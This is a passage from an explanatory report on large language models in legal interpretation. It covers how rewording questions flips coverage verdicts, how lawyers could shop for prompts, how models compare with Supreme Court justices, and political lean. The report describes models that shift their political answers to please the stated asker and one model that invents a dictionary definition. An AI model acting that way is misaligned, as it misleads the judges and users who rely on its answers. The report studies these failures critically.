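|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | No | 9% |
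| No/yes | Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | No | 13% |
| Negation | Is John not covered? | No | Yes | 24% |
| Agreement | Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | No | 24% |
| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | Yes | 50% |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | Yes | 61% |
| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | No | 44% |
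| Options | A: covered. B: not covered. | A | B | 39% |
| Options flipped | A: not covered. B: covered. | B | A | 24% |

In the seventh form, if John is covered, the statement "John is not covered" is false, so a consistent reader disagrees with it and must answer "yes".

The table also shows how a program could do badly just by favoring certain answers, regardless of the question about landscaping. A program that always answered "yes" and always picked option A would find John covered under five forms (yes/no, no/yes, agreement, disagreement with negation, and options) and not covered under the other four. The instruction-tuned version of the smallest Llama split five to four in 129 of the 138 disputes, and its answer to the plain yes/no question was "covered" every time, which looks very much like a tendency to say yes.

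### Reading the probabilities instead of the reply

Purushothama and colleagues ended the question with a cue such as "Final answer is:" and read the model's probabilities for the next word instead of having it write out an answer. They added the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", did the same for "no", and took the larger total as the judgment. If the "yes" words totaled 36 percent and the "no" words 30 percent, with unrelated words making up the rest, the judgment on the plain question would be "covered". For a negated question such as "Is John not covered?", "yes" counted as "not covered" and "no" as "covered".

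They preferred the probabilities to the written reply partly because the probabilities give a graded score, which they needed for the comparison with people, and partly because they give a result even when the reply is muddled. They checked by hand the replies of one model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama without instruction tuning, and the two methods agreed about 97 percent of the time. In 10 replies the probabilities gave the wrong judgment, and in another 23 a human reader couldn't extract a clear answer. In one of those 23, the model wrote that the answer was no because the damage wasn't sudden, and then yes because it was.

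This trade-off is sensible for measurement, but using the probabilities turns that reply into an ordinary "yes" or "no", while a judge who saw the reply itself would at least know not to rely on it. The check also covered only one model, and earlier research had found that the first word can misrepresent the full reply, especially in instruction-tuned models. A chatbot that writes a paragraph before giving its answer could behave differently from anything in this test.

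### How often the answers flipped

Pairing each of the 15 models with each of the 138 disputes gives 2,070 pairs. In 2,061 of them, the nine forms of the question produced both "covered" and "not covered". The other nine pairs were unanimous, and five of those were GPT-4's.

The headline figure makes the models sound more alike than they were, because one stray answer out of nine breaks unanimity. GPT-4 gave exactly one stray answer in 63 disputes and two in another 57. Overall, 18 percent of its answers went against its own majority. For the 15 models together the figure was 32 percent, only slightly better than the roughly 36 percent expected from tossing a fair coin nine times for each dispute.

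These figures count verdicts, so they also answer a complaint about earlier work. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi's test of 2,000 rewordings reported how widely the scores spread but not how often the verdict flips, which is what the parties care about.

Four forms produced 67 percent of the minority answers: disagreement, the two that combine agreement or disagreement with a negation, and the first version of the options. Reversing "yes or no" produced far fewer. The pattern isn't surprising, because earlier researchers had found that language models have trouble with negation and tend to go along with a user who asks for agreement.

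Some of these questions are arguably unfair tests of the models. Purushothama and colleagues admit that people also find it hard to disagree with a negation. Even "Is John not covered?" is ambiguous in everyday English, because "no" often means "no, he isn't". The survey participants saw only one form of the question, so there is no figure for how often people contradict themselves across all nine.

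The objection is somewhat weaker when the four worst forms are left out. On the other five, which a careful lawyer might use, GPT-4 gave the same judgment every time in 92 of the 138 disputes, but it still contradicted itself in the remaining third.

Consistency on these five forms also does not prove quality. The smallest Llama without instruction tuning was unanimous in 109 disputes, more than GPT-4, but it answered "covered" to every plain yes/no question. Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 yes/no questions, and Purushothama and colleagues compare them to a stopped clock. By contrast, the survey majority found coverage in 84 disputes and no coverage in 54.

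Instruction tuning changed the answers unpredictably. The 8-billion-parameter Llama found coverage in 80 disputes before tuning and in none afterward. For Google's Gemma, the number rose from 39 to 131. Each model's pretraining text and the disputes were the same before and after tuning, so the swings can't come from what the models learned about ordinary usage in pretraining.

Tuning also made the probabilities more sensitive to the wording. Purushothama and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For each model, they found the form whose probabilities differed most, on average, from those for the plain yes/no question. In all six pairs of models with and without tuning, this largest distance was greater after tuning. Part of the reason is that tuned models use more of the range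 between 0 and 1, so their probabilities can change more. GPT-4's largest distance was 0.56, for disagreement with a negation. A drop from 82 percent "covered" to 18 percent would give about the same distance.

### What the survey comparison measures

To compare models with people, Purushothama and colleagues gave each dispute a single score:

Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered)

The score runs from −1, when the model is certain the claim isn't covered, to 1, when it is certain that it is. They then asked how well a straight line could predict the percentage of people who said "covered" from the model's score. If the match were perfect, the line would be

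share of people saying "covered" = 0.5 + 0.5Δ

so that a score of 0 would go with an evenly divided public. The measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the survey percentages, from dispute to dispute, that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means the scores track the survey exactly, and 0 means they are no help.

GPT-4 did best, with an R² of 0.60 on the plain yes/no question. Among the instruction-tuned Llamas, R² rose with size, from 0.01 at 1 billion weights to 0.06 at 3 billion, 0.20 at 8 billion and 0.52 at 70 billion. Without tuning, even the largest Llama reached only 0.25. These figures overstate the models' performance, because each is the best result from nine forms of the question. With another form, the largest tuned Llama's scores were negatively correlated with the survey results.

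Despite a decent R², GPT-4's probabilities didn't match the percentages of people who thought a claim was covered. GPT-4's line was much flatter than the ideal one. On that line, a probability of 100 percent that a claim was covered corresponds to a little over 80 percent of people thinking so, and a probability of zero corresponds to about 30 percent. In 2023, Waldon and his coauthors had found that InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, similarly predicted more agreement among people than there was.

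Purushothama and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4 matched the majority's answer. They used the survey itself to choose the best cutoff between "covered" and "not covered", help that a judge wouldn't have. GPT-4 was still wrong in about one dispute in six, compared with about two in five for always answering "covered".

*Generative Gap Filling* gives an example of a bad miss involving Belinda, a sculptor who fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint seeps through the floor. Her policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, with a score of 0.85, but only 17 percent of people agreed. The paper argues that lawyers can choose when to be skeptical because a model's uncertainty is measurable. In Belinda's case, however, the measured uncertainty was low, so it would have given lawyers little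 reason to doubt the model's answer.

The wording of the prompt may partly explain the disagreement, though. It told GPT-4 to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is surely one. The survey asked people whether the policy covered the claim, without pointing them to any phrase, and many may have said no because paint isn't water. If so, GPT-4 and the public were answering different questions. The same mismatch could have affected other disputes and lowered the R².

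The survey also measures public opinion imprecisely. With about 30 answers per dispute, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of around 18 points, so even a perfect model of public opinion would fall short of an R² of 1. On the other hand, prior exposure could have raised the models' scores, since the disputes had been public since 2023 and most of the models might have seen them in training.

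Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, found similar numbers but drew a more favorable conclusion. Martínez took disputes about ordinary meaning from decided American cases and compared models with laypeople, lawyers and judges. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78 percent of the items, or 83 percent where that majority was clear. Martínez concludes that leading models predict what people will agree on about as well as judges do, but no better.

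Purushothama and colleagues consider an error in every five or six cases disqualifying. Martínez, like Arbel and Hoffman, compares the models with judges, who make such errors too. But the test asked yes/no questions, the most stable form in the Georgetown study, so it doesn't show how the models would have done with a less convenient wording. A judge also gains little from a second opinion that is no better than the first, unless it errs in different cases.

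### Shopping for a prompt

By choosing among these nine forms, a lawyer using GPT-4 could have found support for either side in 133 of the 138 disputes. A judge might be suspicious of a brief that asked whether a model disagrees that John is not covered, but the lawyer could still have found support for either side in 46 disputes using only the five milder forms.

Waldon and colleagues call this "prompt shopping", after the old complaint that judges shop for dictionaries. They also worry about "prejudiced prompting", in which a judge who already has a view words the question to support it, perhaps without realizing. Software can now refine prompts automatically, so a party could search for a neutral-sounding question that produces the answer it wants. The other side could do the same, and the judge would then have to decide which question was fairer.

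Waldon and colleagues offer a checklist for anyone who uses these models in legal work. They recommend open models, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one, leaving the losing party no way to question it further. Users should record the exact version, the settings and the whole exchange, including any limit on answer length, since a tight limit favors shorter answers. They should also try several models and prompts, report what each produced, and check factual claims independently. Courts should get help from linguists and AI researchers, or hire clerks who know the field.

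In the Georgetown test, the closed model was the steadiest and matched the public most closely, so a court that followed the advice about open models to get reproducible evidence would have had to accept somewhat worse evidence. Using several prompts, as also advised, doesn't stop a party from reporting only the wordings it likes, unless the court fixes the wordings in advance, as Miller's research plans would.

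Waldon and colleagues would rather judges didn't ask a model for the ordinary meaning at all. They suggest using one to brainstorm instead, by asking for the strongest argument for a reading and then, in a new chat, the strongest argument against it. They tried this on the claim that "physically restrained" requires tangible force. Ministral's argument in favor included the good point that "police physically restrained the crowd" would make no sense if the officers had merely talked people into leaving. It also included a nonexistent Merriam-Webster definition of "restrain". The examples in its argument against the claim were a child told to stay in their room and a person who feels unable to leave a crowded room because of social norms, neither of which would persuade many judges.

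When the model is used this way, prompt sensitivity does little harm, because a different wording produces more arguments to consider. Waldon and colleagues compare the model to a law clerk, who can suggest a reading but whose word doesn't justify a ruling. But the output then no longer counts as evidence of how people use the phrase, which is what Newsom wanted from it.

### Newer models

Every question in the Georgetown test was about whether a particular claim was covered, contrary to Newsom's advice to ask only for a general definition. The model had to answer yes or no immediately, while the survey participants could say that they couldn't decide. Purushothama and colleagues accept that their results may understate what models can do, because they didn't let the models work through intermediate steps.

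Two of them have since worked with Dawson Petersen to test a newer model, GPT-5, in a paper that LegIT lists under 2026 on its *Academic Research* page. They collected new survey answers on similar disputes and gave GPT-5 fewer forms of the question, with and without reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but that its match with human judgments was "still lacking".

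If that result holds up, prompt shopping will become harder, and so will noticing the remaining errors. A judge who rewords a question and gets the same answer every time will trust that answer more, even when most people would disagree with it. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test, with its nine forms of question, on a model released in 2026.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a closer match between people and AI models on a different kind of question. Both groups answered 25 questions about what is reasonable, and their answers broadly aligned. The models' answers varied less than people's. On 19 questions they also differed from people's in a consistent direction, though the gap was extreme on only four. On a question about the detention of immigrants, a model's response was higher than a person's in about 94 percent of pairings.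 Overall, the models appeared more favorable to government and corporations than the people were.

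## Placing models on a scale with Supreme Court justices

Most audits of the political positions LLMs express find that the models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on topics such as unions and free healthcare. Three judge models scored the answers from −100 (entirely right) to 100 (entirely left). Seven of the eight averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, which is too close to zero to rule out chance. The scores probably exaggerate the lean, because the judge models scored a deliberately balanced answer at about 15. Khetan and Khetan also cite a 2025 survey of more than 10,000 Americans, which found that nearly all of the 24 models tested leaned left. The lean is firmer on some topics than on others. When Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues using five kinds of prompt,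 some stances changed with the prompt and others didn't.

These audits measure opinions about policy, which may not affect how a model decides a legal dispute. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing legal decisions by telling models to rule as Supreme Court justices and placing them on the same left–right scale as the real justices. The first version of their paper, *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, compared 31 models with judges, legislators and voters. The revised version covers 43 models, including 2026 models such as GPT 5.4.

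Aldahoul and colleagues gave models the instruction "Pretend you are a U.S. Supreme Court judge ruling on the following case", followed by a description of the case. The models usually had to choose "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". The study used 1,749 cases that the Court decided between 2006 and 2026. The researchers found the individual justices' votes for 1,444 of these, 1,398 in the Supreme Court Database and 46 in Oyez, an online archive about the Court. The other 305 were unsigned orders and similar actions with no record of how each justice voted.

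### How votes become positions

Political scientists can't observe a justice's ideology directly, so they estimate it from votes. The method places two justices close together if they often vote together when the Court divides. A justice's estimated position is called an ideal point. Researchers don't have to label the cases liberal or conservative in advance, because they can infer this from who voted with whom.

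Aldahoul and colleagues used a program whose manual page is MCMCpack's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for One Dimensional Item Response Theory Model*. The program codes a vote for one side of a case as 1 and a vote for the other as 0. The probability that voter *i* votes for side 1 in case *j* is

Pr(vote = 1) = Φ(β_j θ_i − α_j)

Here θ_i is the ideal point of voter *i*, who may be a justice or an LLM. β_j measures how strongly case *j* divides left from right. It is positive if voters on the right tend to favor side 1, and negative if voters on the left do. α_j measures how weak side 1's argument is, regardless of the voter's politics. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50 percent and 1.5 becomes 93 percent.

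As an invented example, suppose a liberal justice is at −1, a conservative justice is at 1, and the employer is side 1 in two cases. The first case, a heated dispute over union fees, has β = 1.5 and α = 0. The second, about a filing deadline, has β = 0.1 and α = −1.5, because almost everyone thinks the employer filed on time.

| Case | Chance that the liberal votes for the employer | Chance that the conservative does |
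|---|---|---|
| Union fees | 7% | 93% |
| Filing deadline | 92% | 95% |

Suppose an LLM votes against the employer in both cases. In the union case, a voter at −1 is about 14 times as likely to vote this way as a voter at 1, so the vote is strong evidence that the LLM belongs on the left. In the deadline case, the voter at −1 is only about one and a half times as likely to do so, so the vote is odd but very weak evidence of the LLM's politics.

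None of these numbers is known at the start, so the program estimates every ideal point and every α and β together. It finds values that make the actual votes likely and gives a range of uncertainty for each. A mirror image of the scale would fit the votes equally well, so the researcher has to specify which end is which. Aldahoul and colleagues put Scalia on the positive side and Ginsburg on the negative side.

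Zero on this scale doesn't mean neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a deviation from a neutrality that nobody has defined. An ideal point involves no comparison with survey answers, so it can't show a tilt like Model C's. If a model falls to the left of a justice, either one might be reading the law wrongly.

### Where the models landed

Scalia, Thomas and Alito are at the right end of the scale. Roberts and Kennedy are slightly to their left, and Kavanaugh, Barrett and Gorsuch are closer to the center. The Democratic appointees are at the left end, along with Stevens and Souter, Republican appointees who voted more often with the liberals.

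No LLM reached the conservative end, and every LLM on the published chart is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B and GPT 5.4 Mini are nearest the center. Calme 3.3 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini and two of Meta's Llama models (3.1 8B and 3.2 1B) are to the left of even Justice Jackson.

Most of the LLMs could have received their positions on the scale without having any political leaning, so those positions don't establish that the models vote like liberal justices. A voter who decided every case by coin toss would side with the liberals about half the time and with the conservatives about half the time, so the program would probably place that voter between the two groups, which is to the left of Roberts. A position near the middle can reflect either moderate views or votes that have little to do with left and right.

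The four models beyond Jackson are harder to explain this way, but they are all small, and their answers deserve the least trust. Llama 3.2 1B was so erratic on survey questions that Aldahoul and colleagues left it out of their issue-by-issue results. On votes in Congress, they list it among the most liberal models in one analysis, while a simpler comparison for a single Congress places Llama 3.2 among the most Republican-leaning. Jackson's own position is also uncertain. The estimates for Democratic appointees have wide margins of error because those justices lose most close cases, and their votes show their direction better than their distance from the center.

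The chart also omits eight of the 40 models in this part of the analysis, apparently because they answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases. Omitting them is defensible, since there is little to plot, but "every model" then means only those that picked a side in at least half of the cases.

A less obvious problem is that the models' own votes helped set the scale they were measured on. At most nine justices vote in a case, while up to 40 LLMs do, and the program gives each voter the same weight. It fits the one dimension that best explains all the votes together, which may partly reflect differences among the LLMs. The 305 cases without justices' votes provide no information about the justices, but they can still affect how far apart the models are placed. So can a case that the justices decided unanimously. Such a case normally provides no information about ideology, and the program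 drops it by default if all voters agree, but one dissenting LLM is enough to keep it in.

The scale places Gorsuch closer to the center than Kennedy, which gives some reason to worry about the scale, because court watchers usually regard Kennedy as a swing vote and Gorsuch as clearly more conservative. There may be an innocent explanation, since Gorsuch replaced Scalia and sat with a different group of colleagues for most of his cases. A researcher could check by estimating the case values from the justices' votes alone and then placing the LLMs on that fixed scale.

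### Agreement with Democratic and Republican appointees

Aldahoul and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on estimating a scale. They calculated how often each model voted with the Democratic appointees and how often it voted with the Republican appointees. Most models agreed with the two groups at similar rates.

They attribute this to the many cases that the Court decides unanimously or nearly so. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are unanimous and a model agrees with the Court in 45 of those. In the other 40, the justices split by party, and the model sides with the Democratic appointees 24 times and the Republican appointees 16 times. Its overall agreement is 69 percent with the Democratic appointees and 61 percent with the Republican appointees. The gap is only 8 points, although the model took the liberal side in 60 percent of the split cases.

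Another of their measures suggests that even this overstates how partisan the typical model's votes were. They scored a model's vote as +1 when it matched the usual vote of the Republican appointees and −1 when it matched that of the Democratic appointees, and calculated how much the scores varied. With scores of this kind,

variance = 1 − (average score)²

so a model that always sided with one party would have a variance of 0, and a model that split evenly would have a variance of 1. The median for the LLMs was 0.99, which corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. The figure doesn't reveal which party got the 55.

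Aldahoul and colleagues measured how often each justice voted with the majority of their own party's appointees. The median variance was 0.30, which corresponds to a justice siding with that group about 92 percent of the time. By this standard, the typical LLM was much less partisan than the typical justice. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the models' votes scattered because the text of a case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If they are right, the models might look more partisan in cases whose politics are obvious from the description, and an average over 1,749 cases would hide this.

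### A liberal answer to a survey, a moderate vote in court

The models looked much more liberal when Aldahoul and colleagues told them to answer as voters. On 46 policy questions from a large 2022 survey, every model was on the Democratic side. But a model's position on the survey poorly predicted its position among the justices. GLM 5 Turbo and Nemotron 3 120B were among the most liberal models on the survey, more liberal than the average strong Democrat, yet they were two of the four nearest the center on the court cases.

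A judge who wants a neutral chatbot may not be able to choose one by its score in a political audit, because the score may not carry over to legal disputes, or even from one policy to another. Aldahoul and colleagues scored the models on separate issues, with 0 for the average strong Democrat and 1 for the average strong Republican. GLM 5 Turbo scored −1.23 on government spending and 1.92 on immigration, which put it to the left of the average strong Democrat on spending and to the right of the average strong Republican on immigration. Its average is on the left, but that would be little help to a judge worried about how it reads an immigration statute.

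GLM 5 Turbo is an extreme example, and it often failed to take a side, which makes its scores less reliable. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3 percent were to the right of the average strong Republican. The models generally lean left on policy, but the evidence that this produces a similar lean in court is much weaker.

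### Changing the instructions

To check whether the models' votes were stable, Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the questions with the temperature set to zero. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the court cases, kappa was at least 0.94 for all 31 models in this check. When they changed the order in which the prompt listed the possible answers, kappa ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The 31 models do not include any of the four nearest the center.

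These answers were steadier than those in the Georgetown test, but the test was also easier. Aldahoul and colleagues describe only a change in the order of the options, which doesn't necessarily change what each option refers to. If a description calls the employer "Side A", a model with a habit of answering "Side A" will give the same answer whether that option comes first or last. Detecting the habit requires swapping the parties' labels, as Purushothama and colleagues did when they flipped their options.

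Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models beyond Jackson, may be an example. With the answer options reordered, its kappa was 0.96 on the court cases but about zero on the 2022 survey questions. It would be surprising if such a small model had firm views about Supreme Court cases and none about gun control. A fixed preference for one label would explain the court result more simply, though the figures don't prove it.

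The instruction to pretend to be a justice could also affect the votes. Aldahoul and colleagues tested role instructions, but only on the survey questions. They started with 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every wording. Average kappa was 0.77 when they reworded the instruction to answer as a voter, 0.72 when they left out the role, and 0.62 when they told the model to answer as an LLM. If a model gives each answer about half the time, a kappa of 0.72 means it changes about 14 answers in 100. They conclude that the role-play doesn't produce the political pattern. That conclusion is fair for those models and questions.

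Ten of the 43 models took a side too rarely to be included in that average. GLM 5 Turbo never took a side on the same question both with the role instruction and without it. A model like this, which answers when told to play a role and otherwise avoids the question, may have no stable position for the role to distort.

No comparable check exists for the court cases, so the survey result offers only indirect reassurance. Aldahoul and colleagues call their estimates "role-conditioned" because they describe the positions a model expresses when told to act as a justice, a legislator or a voter. They warn against treating these positions as commitments the model has in every context. The estimates therefore may not apply when a judge asks a chatbot what "landscaping" ordinarily means without telling it to act as a justice.

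### From a vote to a reading of a statute

Even a stable vote doesn't show the voter's reasoning. In *Bostock*, Justice Gorsuch voted for the employees based on his reading of the words "because of sex." A judge who ignored the text and sympathized with gay and transgender workers would have cast the same vote, and an ideal-point model would treat the two votes as identical. The LLMs in this experiment named only a side, so their answers don't show whether a liberal vote came from a reading of the law or from a preference for one of the parties.

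The experiment also mixes statutory cases with constitutional ones, such as disputes over free speech or the right to bear arms. Aldahoul and colleagues give no separate results for statutory cases, so their scale can't show whether LLMs would be in the same place on those cases alone. Someone could analyze the statutory cases separately without collecting new votes, because the Supreme Court Database records the legal provision at issue in each case.

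The comparison would be worth making because disputes over statutory wording don't always divide the Court by party. In *Yates*, Justice Kagan argued in dissent that a fish was a "tangible object", and Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas joined her. In *Pulsifer*, she wrote the majority opinion against the defendant, while Sotomayor and Jackson joined Gorsuch's dissent in his favor. In cases like these, a justice's views about grammar may matter more than whether they are liberal, and the same could be true of an LLM.

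The models also had far less to read than a court does, since they received a short description of the case instead of the parties' briefs. Such a description leaves out most of the statute and the earlier decisions interpreting it. In *Snell*, the chatbots likewise never saw the insurance form that decided the appeal. A model without the decisive legal detail has to rely on something else, perhaps on which party sounds more sympathetic. Giving it the full record might therefore reduce a political lean, or might strengthen one by offering more arguments to choose from.

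The models may also have learned the cases in training, since most of the 1,749 were public, with their outcomes, long before then. A SCOTUSblog test of three OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 suggests that they had learned at least the famous ones. An earlier version of ChatGPT had wrongly listed Justice Ginsburg as a dissenter in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. The newer models didn't repeat the mistake, and when the tester challenged a correct answer, ChatGPT didn't change it. The newer models still made other errors, at rates that varied by model.

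If an LLM has memorized who won a case, its "vote" may just repeat the result. This would probably make the models look more conservative than their own readings would, because the Democratic appointees lost most of the close cases in this period. So memorization probably doesn't explain why the models landed to the left of Roberts, though it could have hidden a stronger lean. The typical model's votes split nearly evenly, which suggests that most models weren't simply repeating outcomes. But Aldahoul and colleagues didn't test for this. The cleanest test would compare each model's votes on cases decided before and after its training data ends.

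### Forecasting the justices

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 predict the Supreme Court's decision in every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but they predicted too many splits between liberal and conservative justices. This error was most common in politically prominent cases, which the Court often decided on narrow, technical grounds.

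This result is compatible with what Aldahoul and colleagues found, because the two tasks require different information. When the LLMs cast their own votes, the votes barely followed party lines, but when they predicted the justices' votes, the predictions followed party lines too closely. To predict Justice Alito's vote, a model can use what it has learned about Alito. To choose between Side A and Side B without any justice's name, it has only the description of the case and whatever it associates with the parties. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different models and mostly different cases.

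A forecaster can also do well without understanding the law. Stillwell and Harrington found that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. They add that the usual accuracy measures overstated the models' performance. For instance, according to Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, the side that asks the Supreme Court to review a case has historically won at least 66 percent of the time, so a program that always picked that side would be right about that often.

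Scoring individual votes can make a model look even more accurate. If a model predicts that the government will win 5 to 4 and one of those five justices votes the other way, the model is right about eight votes out of nine, or 89 percent, but wrong about who won. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on votes and still make mistakes in the cases where the law was most in doubt.

Researchers forecast the Court this way long before chatbots. *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions* (Epstein 2004) introduces a project in which two political scientists and two legal academics predicted the outcome of every case argued in the 2002–3 term. The political scientists built a statistical model that assumed decisions depend largely on politics and the facts of the case. The model could not be used to interpret a statute, since it contained no information about the ordinary use of words.

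The difference is easier to miss with an LLM because the same program answers both kinds of question in the same confident prose. Instructing the model to "pretend" to be a justice makes the two even harder to tell apart. Its answer may be the one it would give anyway, or it may imitate what the model predicts a justice would do, and that prediction could include the exaggerated partisanship that Stillwell and Harrington observed.

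Correctly predicting a justice's vote can give the opposite answer from reading the statute as ordinary English. In *Arlington Central v. Murphy*, the dispute was over whether "attorneys' fees" include an expert's fee. Justice Breyer voted for the parents seeking the fee, as a good forecaster would have predicted, though he conceded that the phrase more naturally left the expert out.

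## Training data, the person asking and the developer: three sources of tilt

Most models lean left on policy questions, and some may also lean left when they are prompted to act as justices, but neither finding explains where the lean comes from. It could come from the text a model learned from, from hints about who is asking, or from what the developer did after pretraining. The source matters because a judge can delete a hint from a prompt but can't replace a model's training text.

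### The training text

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' opinions on 32 Supreme Court cases with the public's opinions and with five large text collections used to train models. The cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, come from a political-science survey. Each survey question sets out two positions, one of which is the Court's. For example, 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed with the Court that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic.

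Xu and colleagues asked the models the same questions, each in six forms and five times per form, and treated the share of the 30 answers that agreed with the Court as the model's position. Seven of the eight models were open, and the other was GPT-4o, whose answers date from November 2024.

The leaning of a text collection is harder to measure, because nobody can read trillions of words. Xu and colleagues searched each collection for documents about each case, using two topic keywords and the parties' names. For a case on lethal injection, they used "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". In Dolma, an open collection from the Allen Institute for AI, the searches found between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's position) to 5 (strongly for it) or marked it as unrelated. The researchers converted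 the average rating to a probability and used that as the collection's position on the case.

A research assistant rated 60 of the documents by hand, and the rank correlation with Llama's ratings was 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is decent agreement. Documents about *Bostock* averaged 4.75, strongly in favor of the ruling for gay workers, which is believable. But some of the averages look odd. Documents about *Trump v. Vance*, which let state prosecutors seek a president's tax records, averaged 1.51, strongly against the ruling, although 61 percent of the surveyed public supported it. The documents may have been that hostile, or the ratings for that case may be wrong.

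Xu and colleagues then calculated how closely each model's support for the rulings followed the text's support from case to case. A correlation of 1 means the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 means they had no linear relationship. The best evidence comes from two versions of OLMo, the only models trained on exactly the collection examined, which is called Dolma. Their correlations with Dolma were 0.63 and 0.57, and neither version correlated significantly with the public, Democrats or Republicans. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its undisclosed training text, and 0.48 with Democrats, a gap small enough to be chance.

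The 0.63 comes from only 32 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.80. It also doesn't show which way OLMo leans, because it measures support for the Court's rulings, and those rulings include both liberal and conservative ones.

The correlation may not be causal. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma also correlated significantly with Dolma, although their developers haven't disclosed their training data. So a match with Dolma doesn't depend on having trained on it. The pattern probably arises because most developers use similar web text, but similar later training could also produce it.

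Using Llama as the rater is another problem. If Llama leans toward a ruling and therefore rates neutral articles about it as supportive, that leaning skews the measurement of the text. Models that resemble Llama would then appear to match the text when they actually match Llama. The hand check gives some protection, but 60 documents across 32 cases are too few to rule this out.

Xu and colleagues looked for an effect of OLMo's later training and found no significant correlation. But the two later datasets had relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the cases, so the researchers would probably have missed any effect that wasn't strong. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in the leaning of their training text, but doing this from scratch is very expensive.

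### Telling the model who is asking

The same model gives different opinions to different people, which its training text can't explain. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much a model's answers vary this way. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views or expectations. Training on human ratings probably encourages it, because raters tend to prefer answers they agree with.

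In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave three political questionnaires to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questionnaires were the 62-item Political Compass Test, 25 items from a political quiz by the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. They first asked every question without saying who was asking. They then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 Pew survey questions that most divided the parties, changing only a sentence at the start. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and another named a progressive Democrat. They collected 30,990 responses in total.

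For the survey questions, the measure is how far a model's answers are from those of each party's supporters on the scale of possible answers. Suppose a question has four ordered answers, Democrats split evenly between the first two, and Republicans split evenly between the last two. A model that picks the first answer is on average half a step from the Democrats and two and a half steps from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats. The table gives the range across the six models.

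| Stated identity of the asker | Share of the 500 questions on which a model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence about the asker moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican side on most of these questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved from left of center to right of center, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of center. Introducing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI changed the share by no more than five points for any model, so the presence of an introduction doesn't by itself explain the shift.

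The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left when measured by distance. The gap was smaller when measured by the share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats, which fell by 28 to 62 points in the shift to the right and rose by 10 to 17 in the shift to the left. Much of the gap could exist because a model that is already closer to Democrats on three quarters of the questions can't move much further that way.

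Törnberg and Schimmel offer another explanation, that models treat the usual audit question as coming from someone who wants a liberal answer. Using the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time when the asker's identity was not stated, 87 percent for a progressive Democrat and 19 percent for a conservative Republican. When the models were asked to describe the unnamed asker, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. The models placed this person at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. The evidence is therefore stronger that the models predicted the asker would want a liberal answer than that they classed the asker as liberal. Törnberg and Schimmel also caution that a model's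 account of its reasons may not match how it produced its answers.

They also point out that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign of accommodation, because a model with a firm ideology should resist such a cue. This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from only six models. Also, if the conservative sentence brought all the models to roughly the same place, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest, whatever the reason for the shift.

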